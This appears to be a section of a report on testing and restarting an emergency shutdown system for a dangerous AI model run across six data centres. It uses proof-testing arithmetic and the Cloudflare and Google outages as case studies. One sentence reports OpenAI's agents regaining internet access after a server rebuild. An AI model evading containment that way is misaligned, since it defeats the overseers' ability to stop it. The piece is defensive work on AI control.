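Suppose the yearly test finds 80% of a trigger's faults and the other 20% stay hidden for ten years. The average is 0.8 × 0.02 × 1 / 2 + 0.2 × 0.02 × 10 / 2, which is 0.8% + 2%, or 2.8%. Running the same test monthly lowers the average only to about 2.1%, because the 2% from the faults it misses doesn't change. A yearly test that finds 95% of faults lowers the average to about 1.5%. The operator should therefore check which faults its tests miss before testing more often.

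HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* works through the case of a shutdown valve that is fully tested every four years, when the plant closes. Without other tests, the valve's average chance of failure is 3.2%. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reveals whether it has stuck open, but not whether it would close fully. These partial tests lower the average to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests could not lower it below 1.4%.

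Incomplete testing increases the risk of a failed shutdown by a larger factor when switches back each other up. If each actuator has a 2.8% chance of failing instead of 1%, the chance that at least one of the six data centres keeps running rises from 0.06% to about 0.5%. The true figure would be higher, because untested faults accumulate in both actuators over the same years.

### A kill switch that caused an outage

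On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare used a kill switch that had worked many times before, and websites accounting for about 28% of its web traffic failed for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare's engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The company's firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory to check it for attacks, and the engineers were raising that limit to 1 megabyte. They released this change gradually, then noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the new size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off with the kill switch, which sends its instructions to every server within seconds.

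A firewall rule has a filter, which selects traffic, and an action, such as blocking or recording that traffic. The "execute" action runs a second set of rules. The testing tool used an "execute" rule, and nobody had ever applied the kill switch to one. The switch skipped the rule, as the engineers intended, but code that ran afterwards still tried to read the rule's results. There were none, so the code failed and visitors received an error page. The bug had been in the code for years.

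| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The kill switch instruction goes out |
| 08:48 | It has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead staff to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Staff reverse the instruction |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

The bug affected only customers who used both the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software and its standard set of firewall rules. The newer version did not have the bug because it is written in a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake.

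Staff had followed a well-established procedure, so more practice with the usual kinds of rule would not have revealed the bug. They needed to try the switch on every kind of rule, and then check that the rest of the software still worked. The operator of the six data centres can do the same with its inventory by testing a stop on ordinary requests, agents in the middle of a task, background jobs and spare capacity. A new kind of job should not go into service until staff have stopped one in a test.

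Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog post by a reliability engineer, strongly favours kill switches but warns that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new kinds of failure. Cloudflare was using its instant worldwide switch for a task that wasn't urgent. It had promised after November to release settings in stages but had not finished the work, which could take months according to Gergely's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* (2025). Even before finishing such a project, an operator can require staff to use the stop system on one data centre first in routine work, and everywhere at once only in an emergency.

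### Testing the sites in turn

If staff test all five triggers on the same day, all five are least reliable at the same time, just before the next test. Spreading the tests evenly over the year avoids this. For two triggers that back each other up, the difference is modest. If staff test both yearly on the same day, the average chance that both are dead is 1.3 in 10,000, a little worse than the 1 in 10,000 calculated earlier. Scheduling the two yearly tests six months apart lowers it to 0.8 in 10,000.

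The gain against shared faults is much larger. Suppose a bad update silently disables all five triggers. If staff test one site about every ten weeks, they will find the fault after about five weeks on average, instead of six months. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2024) therefore divides the shared part of the failure rate by the number of devices, provided that staff check all the others as soon as one fails its test. With a beta of 5% and five triggers, rescheduling the tests is enough to reduce missed stops due to shared causes from 5 to 1 in 10,000.

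Rotating which sites order the practice stop reveals other faults. If the two votes must come from different countries, eight of the ten pairs of sites should be able to order a stop, and the actuators should reject the other two. Testing one pair a month covers all ten in ten months. The operator should also vary the hour, so that people on call at night have to take part.

While staff test one trigger, the other four must stay ready, and the actuators must be able to accept a genuine order in the middle of a practice. A possible programme is:

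| Test | How often | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed test messages from every trigger site to every actuator | Every minute | Whether an actuator can stop anything |
| The job-ending program, on a few spare servers | Weekly | Faults that appear only at full scale |
| A practice order from two trigger sites | Monthly, with a different pair each time | The job-ending program and the breaker |
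| A genuine stop of one data centre, including its breaker | Every two months, so that each has one a year | Faults that appear only when all six stop together |
| A lapsed permission at one data centre | Yearly at each | An issuing site that wrongly keeps renewing |
| A grid power cut at one data centre | Yearly at each | Power cuts that outlast the test |
| A full stop and restart of all six | Yearly | An opponent who interferes, and staff who have had no warning |

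The programme tests individual parts often but rarely tests the whole system with a full stop. If monthly tests of the parts find 80% of a trigger's faults and the yearly full stop finds the rest, the average chance of a missed stop would be about 0.27%, compared with 1% for the yearly test alone.

Staff should end the jobs and shut down the servers before they open the breaker in a test, because a sudden loss of power can damage stored data. This makes the test less realistic, since a breaker that opens with the servers off might not open under full load. The operator can partly make up for this by having the manufacturer test a breaker of the same model under load, away from the data centre.

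### Backup power and failover

A test of backup power should begin with a real cut in grid power, because batteries and generators can each seem to work until a site needs both. In March 2025, backup batteries failed when one of Google's zones in Ohio lost grid power, according to TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted* (2025).

Repairs that follow a test can create a new weakness. On 14 October 2026, a quarterly generator test revealed problems at a data centre that Google uses in Britain. Google Cloud (2026) reports that someone opened a breaker on one of the site's two main grid connections to allow repairs. On 20 October an underground cable fault cut off the other. The generators should have started, but their controller measured voltage on the grid side of the open breaker, where there was still power, so it sent no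 start signal. A standby controller had the same program and sensors, so it failed in the same way. The batteries ran out, and the servers lost power seven minutes after the cable fault.

The operator should repeat a short test whenever repairs leave equipment in an unusual state. Google has run full tests in which the generators took over the site's load, and on-site staff now practise the new emergency procedure twice per shift.

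An operator testing a shutdown has to check that backup power keeps the stop network and the electricity meters running but does not restart the servers after the breaker has opened. Staff should leave the breaker open while the generators start, and confirm from the meters that the servers stay off.

Stopping a single data centre also tests failover, because the other five have to take over its customers. In October, the extra work strained Google's neighbouring zones, and some databases took up to 95 minutes to begin moving. During the operator's test, staff should also confirm that the freeze holds and no scheduler starts new copies of the model.

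### Outside verification

Staff who built a switch tend to test for the failures they expect. Google plans to have a second team check the generator controllers at new sites within three months of opening. This would catch some mistakes, but both teams have the same employer. An outside verifier has less reason to overlook a failure, and California's officials are studying whether to require developers to use one.

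The verifier should choose the date and the pair of sites, and give only the few hours' notice that critical customers need. It should then confirm the stop independently by sending test requests from several countries and reading the power meters. The verifier doesn't need a signing key, and giving it one would add another target for attackers. The operator should show the verifier a list of untested items, because a gap like Cloudflare's untested "execute" rules is hard to see in records that include only passed tests.

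### Google's red button

Google had built a kill switch before its worldwide outage of 12 June 2025, but the switch did not take effect everywhere until 40 minutes after the outage began. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in full as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes a fault in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota.

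On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of policy change, so it never ran during the gradual release. The engineers had included a "red button" to turn off the check. On 12 June, a person or program entered a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing repeatedly in every region.

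| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They have found the cause and are preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The button is ready |
| 40 minutes | It has taken effect everywhere, and smaller regions start to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google publishes its first notice, late because its status page was also down |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The large region in Iowa recovers |

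Google's delays are relevant even though its button turned off a faulty check to restore service, while the operator's switches turn off the service itself. Google's button already existed, but preparing it took about 15 minutes and applying it took another 15. The operator allows ten seconds to send an order and two minutes to end the jobs. It can meet these limits only if the order needs no preparation. Staff should time every practice from the decision to the confirmed stop to check that the limits are met.

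The Iowa region recovered last because many copies of Service Control restarted together, all read from the same database and overloaded it. Programs can avoid this with randomised exponential backoff, in which a program that gets no answer waits about one second before retrying, then two, then four, with some random variation so that thousands of copies don't retry together. Service Control did not do this properly, so engineers had to limit how many copies started at once and send some of the reads to other databases.

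Ordinary operation would not have revealed this weakness. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) suggests that backoff may be hard to test because a system rarely runs in the conditions that trigger it. A full stop and restart of the six data centres would create those conditions on a day when engineers were ready for them.

### Restarting in stages

Restarting the model safely can take hours, even though stopping it takes minutes. In October 2026, power returned to Google's data halls in Britain at 08:20, but the cloud services were not fully available until 12:11. Storage devices that had lost power without warning took a long time to recover, and engineers held back other services to avoid making the recovery worse. A controlled stop, which ends jobs and saves data first, should allow a faster restart than a sudden power cut.

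The first requirement is that nothing restarts by itself. When power returned to Google's servers, the programs that manage them began to reschedule jobs. This is helpful after an accident, but after a deliberate stop it could restart a dangerous model. The manual reset borrowed from machinery rules should prevent this, and every drill should test it by restoring power and checking that no job starts before the trigger sites approve a restart.

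Before anyone resets an actuator, staff should preserve the evidence by copying the logs, the agents' instructions and the list of credentials in use to storage that the model's servers can't alter. Cutting the power erases a server's memory, so investigators may want to copy the memory of a few machines beforehand, unless the danger calls for an immediate power cut. The operator can also leave one data centre off for investigators to examine, because the other five can serve all users.

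Staff then have to show that the cause is gone. Repairing the component where the trouble first appeared is not enough. In July, OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet after it had rebuilt a server. Staff should check the whole inventory to confirm that every credential the agents held has stopped working and that no instructions remain in a queue. After a false stop, they should find out which triggers voted and why. If they can't find the cause, the operator could offer the simpler backup model or restart the main model without agents while they keep looking.

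They also need to check that they can stop the model again, since the emergency may have damaged a switch. They should restart one data centre with no customers, stop it with both actuators, and restart it again. In October, Google's engineers similarly verified redundant power and storage before they let traffic return.

The operator should readmit customers gradually. The six data centres normally run at half capacity, so total demand would fill three of them. If the first one reopened to everybody, it would face three times the load it can handle. The gateway should admit about a sixth of the customers for each data centre that restarts, beginning with hospitals and others who have no substitute. The operator can ask customers to program their software to wait longer after each failed request (backoff), but it can't rely on them to do so, so the gateway has to enforce the limit.

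If the operator waits 30 minutes for objections after the restart vote and then brings back one data centre every 15 minutes, the whole service returns in two hours. At each step, staff should watch for the behaviour that led to the stop as well as for ordinary errors. They should postpone all other changes to the system until the cause is clear. Cloudflare and Google froze changes after their outages.

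### Who pays for the drills

Drills that stop one data centre disrupt the service little, because failover keeps it running. The yearly full stop is harder to justify to customers. A two-hour stop uses nearly a quarter of the 8.8 hours of downtime a year that a 99.9% availability promise allows. An operator that has to pay refunds for this time will be tempted to skip the drill.

The simplest remedy is for contracts to exclude one announced drill a year, up to a fixed length, from the promised availability. Customers then bear the cost of the interruption, and the operator pays for the staff and the backup model. If the drill overruns, the operator should pay refunds for the extra time, which gives it a reason to make the restart reliable. If a government demands additional drills, it should probably share the cost, because much of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

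The value of a full drill depends on how much it lowers the chance of a missed stop when a genuine order comes. Under the earlier assumptions, a genuine order comes once a year and a missed stop does 1,000 times as much harm as a false one. A yearly drill that does as much harm as one false stop is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. If genuine orders come once in ten years, it has to lower the chance by more than 1 percentage point. An announced drill should do less harm than a false stop, because customers can prepare.

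Process plants face the same pressure. Rausand and Lundteigen explain that a full test of a shutdown valve often means halting production, which is expensive, and that stopping and restarting a plant is itself risky. A plant that adds partial tests can either become safer or do full tests less often at the same level of safety. With the monthly tests described earlier, which find 80% of faults, the operator could go 4.7 years between full tests and still have a 1% chance of a missed stop per trigger. This would save money, but a fault that appears only when all six data centres stop together could stay hidden for years.
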